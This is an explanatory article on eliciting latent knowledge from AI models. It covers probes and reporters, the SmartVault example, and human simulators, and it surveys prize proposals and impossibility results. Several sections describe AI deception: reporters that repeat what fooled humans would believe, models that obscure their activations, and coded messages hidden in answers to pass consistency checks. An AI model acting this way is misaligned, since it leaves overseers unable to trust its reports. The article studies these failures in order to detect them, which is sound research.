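# Reading a model's internals with a trained reporter: goal-agnostic and adversarial models

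## What is a reporter, and what is it meant to read?

In AI safety research, a reporter is a model trained to answer questions about the information held in another neural network, using that network's internal computations as its input. Reporters are meant for cases where a network infers a fact and uses it, but nobody could tell from its output. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named this problem, and researchers have since built many devices to address it, most of them much simpler than the reporter the paper describes. The target model is the network under examination. A reader is any trained device that turns the target model's internal computations into a score or a statement about what they contain.

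### Between input and output

A language model takes in and produces text, but it computes with numbers. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers, which then passes through a series of layers. For each token, a layer mixes in information from earlier positions in the text, transforms the result using the model's weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. After the last layer, a formula turns the list at the last position into a probability for every possible next token.

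The lists of numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. Its weights are set during training and stay the same whatever the user types. Activations are computed anew for each input, so they are where to look for how the model has interpreted a particular text.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), for example, describes a small language model called Othello-GPT. It was trained on transcripts of Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by trapping them between two of their own. Each transcript is only a sequence of squares, and the model never received the rules or a picture of the board. Each of its eight layers produces an activation of 512 numbers for every move, so thirty moves into a game it has computed 240 activations, or about 123,000 numbers. It outputs a probability for each of the sixty squares on which a player might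 move. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

Li and colleagues found the board position in Othello-GPT's activations, even though that output doesn't show which squares hold black discs. They trained a small second network to take one list of 512 numbers and label a given square black, white or empty. At the best layer, it got 1.7% of labels wrong. A network of the same kind, trained on an Othello-GPT with random weights, got about 26% wrong, which is good evidence that the first network was reading the board from the activations rather than working it out from the moves. They then altered the activations until the reading for a single square flipped and let the computation continue. The predicted moves shifted towards those legal on the altered board, so Othello-GPT also uses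 the board position it holds. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

### The SmartVault

Anyone can check an Othello board. Christiano and colleagues were after cases where nobody can check, and they built a thought experiment around one.

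The SmartVault is a building that guards a diamond, with so many sensors and moving parts that an AI system has to run it. The core of that system is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show if the vault carried them out. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for action sequences whose footage they would approve. Many of those sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. The search may eventually find one that ends with the diamond gone and a screen in front of the camera showing a diamond. People would approve it because the predicted footage would look perfect.

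Once the screen is up, the footage depends on the screen and no longer on the room, so a predictor that correctly forecasts the footage from the actions must compute something that tracks the screen. This information about the screen is an example of latent knowledge, which is information that a model uses but that is not stated in its outputs and that its questioners cannot check.

Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of what it means for a model to "know" something, so they work from a list of signs. The question should concern a plain fact about the world, some feature of the model's computation should correlate robustly with that fact, and that correlation should be the reason the model predicts well. Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board fits all three signs well.

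"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes giving the predictor a second output "head", a final stage that shares all the computation the predictor uses to work out what is going on. The first head produces footage. The second, the reporter, answers questions in plain language, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The paper prefers this to installing more cameras and other sensors. It argues that extra sensors may work for a while, but that nothing guarantees they will keep working against more sophisticated plans, and that needing ever more equipment to protect a diamond from its own vault is an uneasy position.

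People train the reporter by asking it about easy scenes, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and rewarding correct answers. They hope it will keep answering truthfully about scenes they cannot follow. But it could instead learn to report what a person watching the footage would believe, since that also produces correct answers in the easy scenes.

### Why asking the model is not enough

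A separate reporter is useful because a language model's own answers may not reflect what it believes, even if it has no intention to deceive. Like its other outputs, those answers are shaped by training that rewarded text that resembles what people write or that people rate highly. Christiano and colleagues expected it to become increasingly unclear whether such models use words to explain their own beliefs or to predict what a human would say.

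Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, compared five language models' answers about code security with what probes could read from their internals. The models reviewed pairs of Python functions, one with a security flaw and the other with the flaw repaired. When asked for a yes-or-no verdict, they gave the same answer for both versions in 72–97% of cases. Wiryadi also fitted a probe to each model. A probe is a small reader, often a single linear formula, that outputs a score for one property, here the presence of a flaw. On the types of flaw it had trained on, the probe classified 72–77% of functions correctly, while the models' own answers were right about half the time.

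A detector's accuracy depends on the cut-off between "flawed" and "sound", so researchers usually also report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC). AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a detector gives three flawed functions scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two sound ones 0.5 and 0.2. The flawed function scores higher in five of the six possible flawed-sound pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect detector gives 1, and anything below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank cases backwards.

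Wiryadi's probes scored between 0.77 and 0.85. For comparison, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) covers ten probes for a model's unspoken awareness that it is under test. The best had a median AUROC of 0.66 over four benchmarks, and several others landed between 0.45 and 0.56, which is little or no better than a coin. (A model organism, in this field, is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw or secret so that they can try out methods on it.)

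The probe did less well on types of flaw absent from its training, ranking the flawed function above its repair in only 61–67% of pairs. There are also better ways to ask the models themselves. When Wiryadi let them reason first and then compared the probabilities they assigned to "yes" and "no", ignoring the word they wrote, the probe still did better for all five models, but the difference was statistically significant for only one.

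A probe's lead over the model's own answers can also overstate the model's unspoken knowledge, because the probe may be picking up information that is obvious from the input text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports a probe on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that sorted user requests by the capabilities they call for with 94% accuracy, while the same model, asked in words with four worked examples, reached 68%. However, a classifier that used only word counts from the request reached 83%. On 220 requests written to contain misleading wording, the probe scored 60%, against 36–39% for classifiers that saw only the text. The model's internals therefore did hold something more for the probe to read, but much less than the first comparison suggests.

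Factual recall is perhaps the clearest case. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a given book. They defined knowledge of an answer as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which a scoring method ranks the right one higher. This is close to an AUROC computed separately for each question. A probe on the activations beat every score they derived from the models' output probabilities. The relative gap averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Google's Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

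### What a reader needs

Reading a model's internals first requires access to them. Auditors have black-box access when they see only a model's outputs, and white-box access when they have its full activations, weights and architecture. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. But developers decide who gets more, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders' access to the internals of leading systems remains highly limited. That is why so much of the published work uses open-weight models, which anyone can download. For the same reason, Wiryadi suggests having an open model review the code that a closed model writes, and reading the open model's internals. This is a sensible workaround for catching bugs, but it reveals only what the open model has detected, not what information the closed model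 had.

Most readers also need labelled examples, which are activations paired with known right answers. For Othello, a short program can generate the labels. Wiryadi took them from records of repaired software. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports that the number required can be small. In the SmartVault, though, people can't label the scenes they want the reader for, because those scenes fool everybody. They therefore have to train a reader for latent knowledge on questions they can check, then find grounds to trust its answers to the rest.

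### From a one-line formula to a language model

The simplest reader is the linear probe. It takes an activation, multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight, and adds up the results:

score = θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂ + … + θₙaₙ

Here the a's are the activation, and training adjusts the θ's so that positive examples score high and negative ones score low. A text produces one activation per token, so the probe first pools them, for instance by averaging.

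Several variants are nearly as small. A cosine probe learns no weights and checks whether an activation points more towards the average positive example or the average negative one. An attention probe also learns which tokens deserve the most weight. The probe that read Othello-GPT's board had one extra layer, which let it pick up patterns that no weighted sum can express. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces probing back to 2016, when it began as a way to diagnose where a network holds different information. Developers have since adapted it into safety monitors, partly because probes need little extra computation when the target model already computes its activations.

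A reporter can answer different questions about a model's activations, whereas a probe answers only the one it was trained on. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned a language model on activations paired with questions and answers about them, so that users could ask it open-ended questions, including what hidden instructions the target model was following. *Activation Oracles* describes a broader version of this method, which produced reporters that detected misaligned goals in other models without being trained on that task.

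*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, describes a reporter that takes no questions. One copy of a model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, so training needs no labels. When the target model was given a couplet to finish, the description mentioned the rhyme word "rabbit" before the model had written it. On 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test, descriptions showed signs that a model thought it was being evaluated, compared with under 1% of real conversations. The descriptions also contain mistakes. One cited a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text, and Anthropic advises looking for recurring themes instead of trusting single statements.

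If a single number inside the predictor tracked the diamond, Christiano and colleagues point out, one could just look at that number instead of training a reporter. Their hard cases are ones where a familiar human idea corresponds to a very complicated function of the internals. A small probe will miss that function. A large reader might find it, but also has the capacity to produce whatever structure its evaluators hope to see, even if it isn't there.

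### Two kinds of target model

The discussion so far applies whatever goals the target model has, if it has any. Target models range from goal-agnostic to adversarial. A goal-agnostic model has no unconditional preferences about the state of the outside world, and the standard candidate is a pure predictor such as Othello-GPT. An adversarial model has goals of its own and acts to keep its reader from learning something.

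The claim at issue is that building a working reader looks feasible for a goal-agnostic model but not for a capable adversarial one. The pseudonymous writer porby gives the reasoning in a *FAQ* on goal agnosticism. Scrambling one's own activations is a means to some further end, so a model with no such ends has no motive to do it. A model that has such ends and understands its situation would find harder-to-read activations useful for almost any goal. porby concludes only that goal agnosticism gives tools for reading internals "a chance to work".

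A reader can fail even when nobody is hiding anything. Before their more elaborate probe succeeded, Li and colleagues tried linear probes on Othello-GPT. Those got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, only slightly better than on a network with random weights, which suggested that the board had no simple linear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that it does have one, in which each disc is encoded as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Black is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe for black had to read a signal whose sign kept flipping. With the labels changed to "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe came close to perfect accuracy on games it had not trained on, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found.

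Like Othello-GPT, the SmartVault's predictor only makes predictions. It forecasts footage and has no goal for the diamond; the danger comes from the search that uses its forecasts. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the 2021 work, therefore describes the core difficulty as translation, or learning how an AI's model of the world maps onto a human's. Researchers could check each reading of Othello-GPT against the real board and see that they had asked in the wrong terms, but the vault's owners have only the footage to check against.

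## Why might a reporter learn to say what people would believe?

A reporter can correctly answer all the easy questions that people use to train it in two ways. A direct translator answers with what the predictor represents as true. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the same footage, and answers with that. Christiano and colleagues, who named both, worry that training will produce the human simulator even if neither the predictor nor the reporter has any reason to deceive.

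### Two models of one vault

They start by assuming that the SmartVault's predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from "there is a screen in front of the camera" to "the camera shows a diamond" means that the picture depends on the screen, and the net stores the probability of each picture with and without the screen. Calculating the probabilities of the other variables from the values of some is called inference.

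The predictor's variables could range from the voltage on a wire to the location of a robber. The predictor sets the variables for the footage so far and the proposed actions, infers the others, and outputs probabilities for the later footage. The people who label the training data have their own Bayes net, with variables such as "robber", "camera" and "diamond". They watch the whole video, look at the actions, infer what happened, and use that to answer the question.

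A direct translator needs a rule for each human concept. Suppose the predictor tracks what occupies every point in space, while people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator searches the points for the diamond and checks which of those descriptions fits its location, without needing the footage.

The human simulator takes only the early footage, the actions and the predicted later footage from the predictor, and runs the human Bayes net on them. If a screen shows a perfect picture of the diamond, a person would conclude that the diamond is safe, so the human simulator answers that it is. The vault's owners therefore still have a search that rewards plans for fooling the camera.

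Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are much messier than this. But they want a training method that works however the predictor reasons, so they treat one coherent case of failure as enough to reject a method. They describe their research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" looks for such a case. A counterexample shows that a method could fail, but not how often it would.

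### What labels can settle

Suppose people label 1,000 scenes and get 990 right. In the other ten, glare on the display case makes an empty pedestal look occupied, so they label the diamond as present. The direct translator reports those ten scenes correctly and so matches only 990 labels, while the human simulator repeats the mistakes and matches all 1,000. Training that rewards only agreement with the labels will therefore favor the human simulator.

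This happens only if the errors follow a pattern. If the ten wrong labels were accidental and unrelated to anything in the scene, the human simulator couldn't predict them either, and both reporters would score about 990.

Christiano and colleagues think that labelling errors are manageable. Trainers could penalise an answer only when people are confident that it is wrong. They could have another AI point out ways in which the labellers might be mistaken, or find the few labels that push the reporter most strongly towards simulation and recheck them. If 10,000 labels were enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should do no harm. But even with all 1,000 labels correct, both reporters score 1,000, so the outcome depends on which one training happens to reach first or which is easier to represent.

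Scenes that fool an onlooker but have correct labels would distinguish a reporter that says what is true from one that says what the onlooker would believe. A trusted person could make some by operating the vault, tampering with the camera on purpose and recording what really happened. Say there are a hundred software flaws that a person might think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An onlooker who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates this onlooker gets the label wrong. Unfortunately, a reporter that simulates a more thorough onlooker, who checks all hundred, gets it right.

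The same thing happens if AI assistants help the labellers understand more of the world. The reporter can simulate people with assistants, and it will then fail only on tampering that those people would miss, such as an attack that corrupts the camera's memory through a physical effect no human has studied. Christiano and colleagues expect such cases to exist, because training a large network to predict may uncover regularities with far fewer resources than any process that also has to explain them to people.

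### When the concepts don't match

Having people adopt the predictor's own Bayes net and label scenes with it, instead of relying on explanations, may not work because the best net for predicting footage may contain no variable for "diamond". Christiano and colleagues call this ontology mismatch, where a model's ontology is the set of things it uses to describe the world. Researchers found a mild case when they probed an Othello network for black and white and found that it stored "mine" and "yours" instead.

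A more demanding example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The imagined people see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects. One type of object sits still, another flickers, and a third drifts diagonally. Each object is a particular pattern of cells. A reporter that translates must store those patterns, which takes space proportional to the number of cells in them. The rules people use for how the objects behave grow more slowly. If the patterns are large enough, simulating the people takes a shorter program than translating for them.

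Christiano and colleagues didn't expect a real mismatch to be as clean as this one. They were more worried about models with useful internal categories that no human would recognise as categories. They were also unsure how much of the remaining difficulty this accounts for, and said it could be 50% or 5%.

### Penalising the human simulator

If correct labels can't choose between the two reporters, something else in the training has to. The usual tool is a regulariser, a penalty added to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

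total loss = error on labelled questions + λ × penalty

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty. When both reporters answer every labelled question correctly, training favours the one with the smaller penalty. The task is to find a penalty that is larger for the human simulator than for the other reporter, and Christiano and colleagues tried five.

**Complexity.** A direct translator can be more complex than a human simulator, even though it needs only definitions of the concepts in the questions, while the simulator has to contain an entire model of how people reason. The human model has a fixed size, but the predictor can be as large as its builders like, and the definitions can outgrow the human model, as the Game of Life example shows.

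**Computation.** To answer even one question, the human simulator must run inference through the human Bayes net, whereas the translator looks up something the predictor has already inferred. In a large predictor, the lookup also takes a lot of computation, because even a brief check of each variable adds up when there are 10 trillion. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalizing computation than about the previous penalty. If the training scenes posed hard enough puzzles, human-style inference would also be slow, and the translator could avoid that work by reusing the predictor's inferences. They leave open whether anyone can build such a set of scenes.

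Trainers could discourage a human simulator by penalizing the reporter for all the computation behind whatever it reads. The simulator needs the footage, which the predictor works out last, after it has worked out what happens to the diamond. If a robber swaps the diamond for a picture on a screen that later rips, the translator can answer once the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator also needs the predictor to compute whether the rip will show on camera.

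In the counterexample, a more careful robber first rigs the camera so that the tampering can't be detected, and only then decides whether to steal the diamond. At that point people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, though the robber may still steal it. A reporter can save computation by stopping as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think it is. Here it reports that the diamond is safe because the second condition has been met.

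**Working with many predictors.** A translator works only with the predictor it was trained on. If it reports a diamond whenever that predictor's variables 38 and 187 are equal, it will produce gibberish when attached to a different predictor. A human simulator works with any predictor that represents the footage in the same way, so trainers could penalise reporters that work with many predictors. But a human simulator can avoid this penalty by storing a description of the predictor it was trained with, checking a few details before each answer, and outputting nonsense if they don't match. The description takes up little room if the predictor is simple to describe, such as a simulation of many atoms that follow a few laws.

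**Inconsistency.** This penalty compares answers across many scenes, and a numerical example shows what it could catch. Suppose that some harmless-looking pattern of memory access, X, often corrupts the camera. Given X, the predictor puts the chance of successful tampering at 49% and the chance that the vault stops the robber at 1%. People don't know what X does and would put each at 1%. The predicted footage shows a safe diamond about half the time, and whenever it does, people see two explanations that strike them as equally likely. The two reporters therefore give these answers:

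| Given X | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both at once | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | about 0.5% | about 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | under 1% | about 6% |

The human simulator rarely reports both tampering and a safe diamond, because it guesses causes from the footage and either one is enough to explain what the footage shows. The direct translator doesn't guess from footage, so its answers lack this pattern, and trainers could penalise reporters that show it.

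A cleverer human simulator could adjust its stories until the pattern disappeared. It would have to identify where people's expectations go wrong, but a medium-sized model might be enough for that, without running the huge predictor many times. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human model, a model only twice the size of the human model could identify many of the same errors with a tiny fraction of the computation. Christiano and colleagues consider this last counterexample far from conclusive, and think some consistency check might still give the direct translator a large advantage.

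Most of these counterexamples require a predictor that is vastly larger than a model of human reasoning, or one that needs a lot of compute for each further step of inference. They are weak evidence of how a probe or a language-model reporter will behave on the networks people use now. For practical use, Christiano and colleagues suggested training many reporters with different penalties and data, and distrusting any plan that even one of them flags as tampering. A bad reporter will probably err by repeating what a fooled human would say, so one warning should count for more than a majority of reassuring answers.

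### What the prize entries added

In early 2022 the center invited the public to submit better proposals. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. It paid out $274,000 in all, including payments for 24 honourable mentions. To win, a proposal had to survive every counterexample the center had already listed. The center then found a new counterexample to each family of winning proposals.

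The most popular winning idea was to train a reporter whose answers help another AI. This second model receives the answers and has to reconstruct the predictor's activations, for instance, or forecast what happens next. True answers about the vault should help it, whereas a human simulator's answers contain nothing beyond what the footage already shows. Rewarding the reporter for being useful should therefore favour translation. (Simply rewarding it for varied answers would fail, since it could use the activations as dice and pick at random among the stories that fit the footage.)

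But a reporter can be useful without being truthful. It could hide a code in its choice of words, which trainers can block by allowing only short, fixed answers and checking that they agree with one another. A subtler reporter would encode information by choosing among the stories that people would find plausible. For example, it might put its message into claims about the far side of the moon, which nobody's observations contradict. Trainers can drop questions like that, but they have to ask about tampering, and if tampering fools the camera, the footage is by definition compatible with either answer. The center didn't show that such a code would always be practical to compute. It counted this as an extra pessimistic assumption, which is why these proposals won prizes.

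Another winning proposal would require the reporter's answers to change smoothly. Suppose a robber needs one second to raise the screen, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of video. Almost the same thing happens in the vault on the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator's answer switches from "stolen" to "safe". Trainers could penalise such jumps if they could tell that two situations are almost identical. The obvious way is to check whether the predictor's activations are close, but this could fail because a predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences, where inserting a "not" is a very small edit that reverses the meaning.

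A third approach has the reporter edit the predictor. The evaluator picks an answer, such as "the diamond is safe", and asks for the smallest change to the activations that would turn it into "the diamond is gone". The predictor then runs its remaining computation from the edited state, and the evaluator asks further questions. This time the evaluator knows the truth however complicated the scene is, because the evaluator stipulated it, and so can detect a human simulator that answers from the footage. The simulator can avoid detection by making the edit a coded note. When it reads the note, it simulates a person who has been told about the stipulation, and its answers fit perfectly. A note may also be a much smaller edit than changing everything the predictor represents about the diamond.

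Other entrants proposed restricting the reporter's information, either by limiting how many activations it can read or by compressing them until nobody could reconstruct the footage. But a human simulator may need less information than a translator does. An ideal compressor might even do the simulation itself, keeping only what people would conclude and discarding everything they wouldn't understand.

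Another proposal is to start with a weak predictor, for which translation may well be the simplest way to answer questions. Trainers could then enlarge the predictor in many small steps and penalise each reporter only for how far it departs from the previous one. The Alignment Research Center connects this with a common hope among machine learning researchers that a system which is honest early in training will stay honest because doing so takes only small updates. The hope fails if the predictor acquires a new way of predicting partway through. For example, a predictor for the Game of Life might begin by tracking cells and later start tracking moving shapes. Translating the shapes requires an entirely new set of translations, even while the shapes contribute little to the predictions, so adding a human simulator for that part could be a smaller change. The reporter would then accurately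 report only part of the predictor's knowledge.

### The 2026 impossibility theorems

The argument so far is informal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) restates the problem mathematically and proves that a broad class of training methods can't guarantee a solution.

They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with two extra kinds of variable. One stands for an agent's decision, here its answer to a question, and the other for its utility, the score that training is meant to raise. Arrows into the decision show what the agent can observe. In their running example, an AI receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and has to say whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the AI may be able to infer it. But the developers can reward only what they can observe, and they have no record of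 sunshine, so the diagram can't have an arrow from sunshine to the score.

The framework separates truthfulness from honesty. A truthful answer matches the real world. An honest answer is the agent's own best guess: for a question about a variable Y, the answer y is honest if

P(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the agent observes)

for every other value y′, where P is the probability in the agent's own model of the world. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy, and who repeats one of their rare mistakes, is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the two coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the question. Rewarding true answers would then reward honest ones, provided the developers could always tell which answers are true.

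Friedl and colleagues illustrate the problem with code review. An engineer labels snippets of code as correct or faulty and never makes a mistake. An AI trained on these labels might learn to predict whether code is correct, or it might learn to predict what the engineer would say. Both policies are perfect on the training set, but they can give different answers on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to spot. Friedl and colleagues call an AI with the second policy an evaluation simulator, a more general name for the human simulator, since the evaluator need not be a person.

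Theorem 5.1 shows that if evaluators make learnable mistakes during training, every agent that does as well as possible in training is an evaluation simulator. Mistakes are learnable when the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth. The theorem generalizes the example of the ten labels spoiled by glare.

Theorem 5.2 covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method does not distinguish between agents that perform equally well in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares a scoring rule that rewards the truth with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. As long as the evaluator is right, the same behaviour is optimal under both. An agent that has in effect learned the agreement rule therefore passes every test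 in training but gives wrong answers in cases that would fool the evaluator.

Theorem 5.2 is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that correct labels, however many there are, don't guarantee an honest agent. Most of that conclusion is already contained in the premise that the training method is indifferent between two agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The theorem doesn't show that an evaluation simulator is likely. It would hold even if the method produced honest agents 999 times in 1,000, so long as the developers couldn't rule out the exception.

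The argument applies to training methods that give feedback only on behaviour and don't favour one equally capable agent over another. It doesn't cover methods with a built-in preference for honest agents, such as the one the five penalties were meant to supply. Nor does it cover methods that draw their feedback from a model's internals, which Friedl and colleagues leave to future work. If trainers judge a reporter only by comparing its answers with human labels, the translator and the simulator still tie, even if the reporter reads activations. The internals have to affect the reward or the choice between reporters, not just serve as input.

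Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI's model of the world contains the same variables as the real environment, and that questions refer unambiguously to those variables. The failure they prove can therefore occur even without ontology mismatch, where human and machine concepts differ. When there is a mismatch, it is also unclear what an honest answer would be, since the question may refer to something the AI's model doesn't contain.

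### Describing a better evaluator

Some of the contest entrants proposed using simulation to get better answers. Trainers would collect judgements from a series of increasingly careful evaluators and label each judgement with the evaluator's place in the series. The model would learn how answers change as evaluators improve, and the trainers would then ask for the answer at a place far beyond any they could collect. The Alignment Research Center doubted that this would work, because the model would learn how the real data came about at each place in the series. Given a place that no real process could have produced, it might treat the number as a typing error, or do anything else.

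Harris, Corra and colleagues tried a version of the idea in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026). Each training prompt begins with a label that describes, in words or percentages, who will judge the response. After training, the label describes an ideal judge. The reasoning is that if a model is going to give evaluators what they want, one should describe an evaluator who wants the right thing and can't be fooled.

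In their first experiment, Harris and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on political texts written from four slanted points of view, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, each labelled with its slant. They then tested the model with a label it had never seen, "unbiased". An AI grader found that it treated opposing sides even-handedly in 64.8% of prompt pairs, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same texts without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels, so the meaning of the labels mattered. But the original model, given the same "unbiased" instruction and no slanted training, reached 82.0%, so the labels undid a little under half of the damage from the training. Harris and colleagues treat the result as only an indication of direction, because the grader came from the same family of models as the one that wrote the training texts.

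The second experiment is closer to the problem of telling people what they believe. Qwen2.5 7B had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. When the user was wrong, correcting them earned the model 1 point, while agreeing earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. A label gave the suggestibility as a percentage, which ranged from 33% to 100% during training. Harris and colleagues set it to 0% at test time. On average, the model then endorsed wrong sums 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after training without labels, and its overall accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5%. In six of the nine training runs, the model learned to follow the label, but in the other three it stayed about as sycophantic as the original model.

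In this set-up, correcting the user already received a higher reward than agreeing for half of the range of suggestibility used in training. The model was trained on many examples with evaluators who preferred the truth, and only had to generalize to one who preferred it more strongly. The vault's owners have no such evaluator for the scenes they care about. People can also easily check both tasks, which was necessary for measuring the results but means that neither experiment tested whether a model would reveal something its judges couldn't find out. Harris and colleagues discuss the worry that a model may give less weight to a label describing an implausibly good evaluator. They expect it to treat such labels as accurate to some extent, but say they are uncertain.

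## What can a simple probe recover?

To act as a human simulator, a reporter needs enough capacity to model how people reason. A linear probe lacks that capacity because it only computes a weighted sum of the activations, so if it gets a hard question right, the target model must have done nearly all the computation. Researchers often prefer a weak reporter for this reason. A large one might work out the answer itself from other facts in the activations, so its success would be poor evidence that the target model had worked out the answer.

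A small probe can still fail the SmartVault's owners by reporting what people believe rather than what is true. An estimate of what people believe would help a model predict human writing, so the model may well compute one. A probe could then read that estimate from the activations with a single weighted sum, without simulating anybody, and it would do well on every question that people can check.

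### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose researchers want a probe that separates true statements from false ones. They begin with statements whose labels they are sure of, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country", and run each one through the target model. From one layer they save the activation at the last token, because information in these models flows only forwards and no earlier position has drawn on the whole sentence. Call that list of numbers h. The probe then computes

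p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w·h is the weighted sum, b is a constant that shifts it, and the sigmoid maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. A total of 2 becomes 0.88, 0 becomes 0.5, and −2 becomes 0.12. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. A quicker method, difference in means, subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones and uses the result as w.

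Researchers also have to choose which layer to probe. Early layers carry little of the signal, and a probe on a late layer may pick up what the model is about to output. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) proposes using the earliest layer at which the probe's AUROC is at least 95% of the way from 0.5 to its best value across layers. If the best layer scores 0.90, that is the first layer to reach 0.88.

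Someone has to set a threshold to turn a score into a yes-or-no classification. For lie detectors, a common choice is the score that flags 1% of the model's answers to ordinary, harmless instructions.

The last step is to test the probe on material unlike its training data. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used statements on six topics, including animals, chemical elements and inventions, and trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the test on Meta's LLaMA 30B and added a seventh set of statements about capital cities. Their probes, which were small networks rather than single formulas, classified between 69% and 97% of the unseen statements correctly, depending on the topic and the layer.

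### A probe without labels

All of this needs labels, which nobody can provide for scenes that fool everyone. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method meant to work without labels. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to the same question.

They write out each question with both answers, for instance "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and call the two texts x+ and x−. The texts obviously differ in their last word. To stop the probe from using that, they subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Then they fit the sigmoid formula as before, but to minimise a different loss:

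loss = (p(x+) − (1 − p(x−)))² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

averaged over all the questions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. The other term pushes the lower probability towards 0, since otherwise the probe could answer 0.5 to everything.

If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the first term of the loss compares 0.9 with 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the squared difference is 0.01. The second term is the square of the smaller probability, 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. A probe that always answered 0.5 would have a loss of 0.25, and one that gave exactly 1 and 0 would have a loss of zero. The method averages 0.9 and 0.8 to get 0.85, so its final answer is "yes".

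If the probe gave 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No", the loss would also be 0.05. The training can therefore separate answers into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored each probe using whichever labeling of the groups made it more accurate, so no probe could score below 50%.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also placed a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one, to see whether the models would continue the pattern. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was early evidence that a probe could still recover the right answer when the model's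 output got worse.

### Other features that fit

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of the questions has the structure that the method relies on to distinguish truth from other features. For example, suppose the probe gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero, as it would be for a perfect truth detector.

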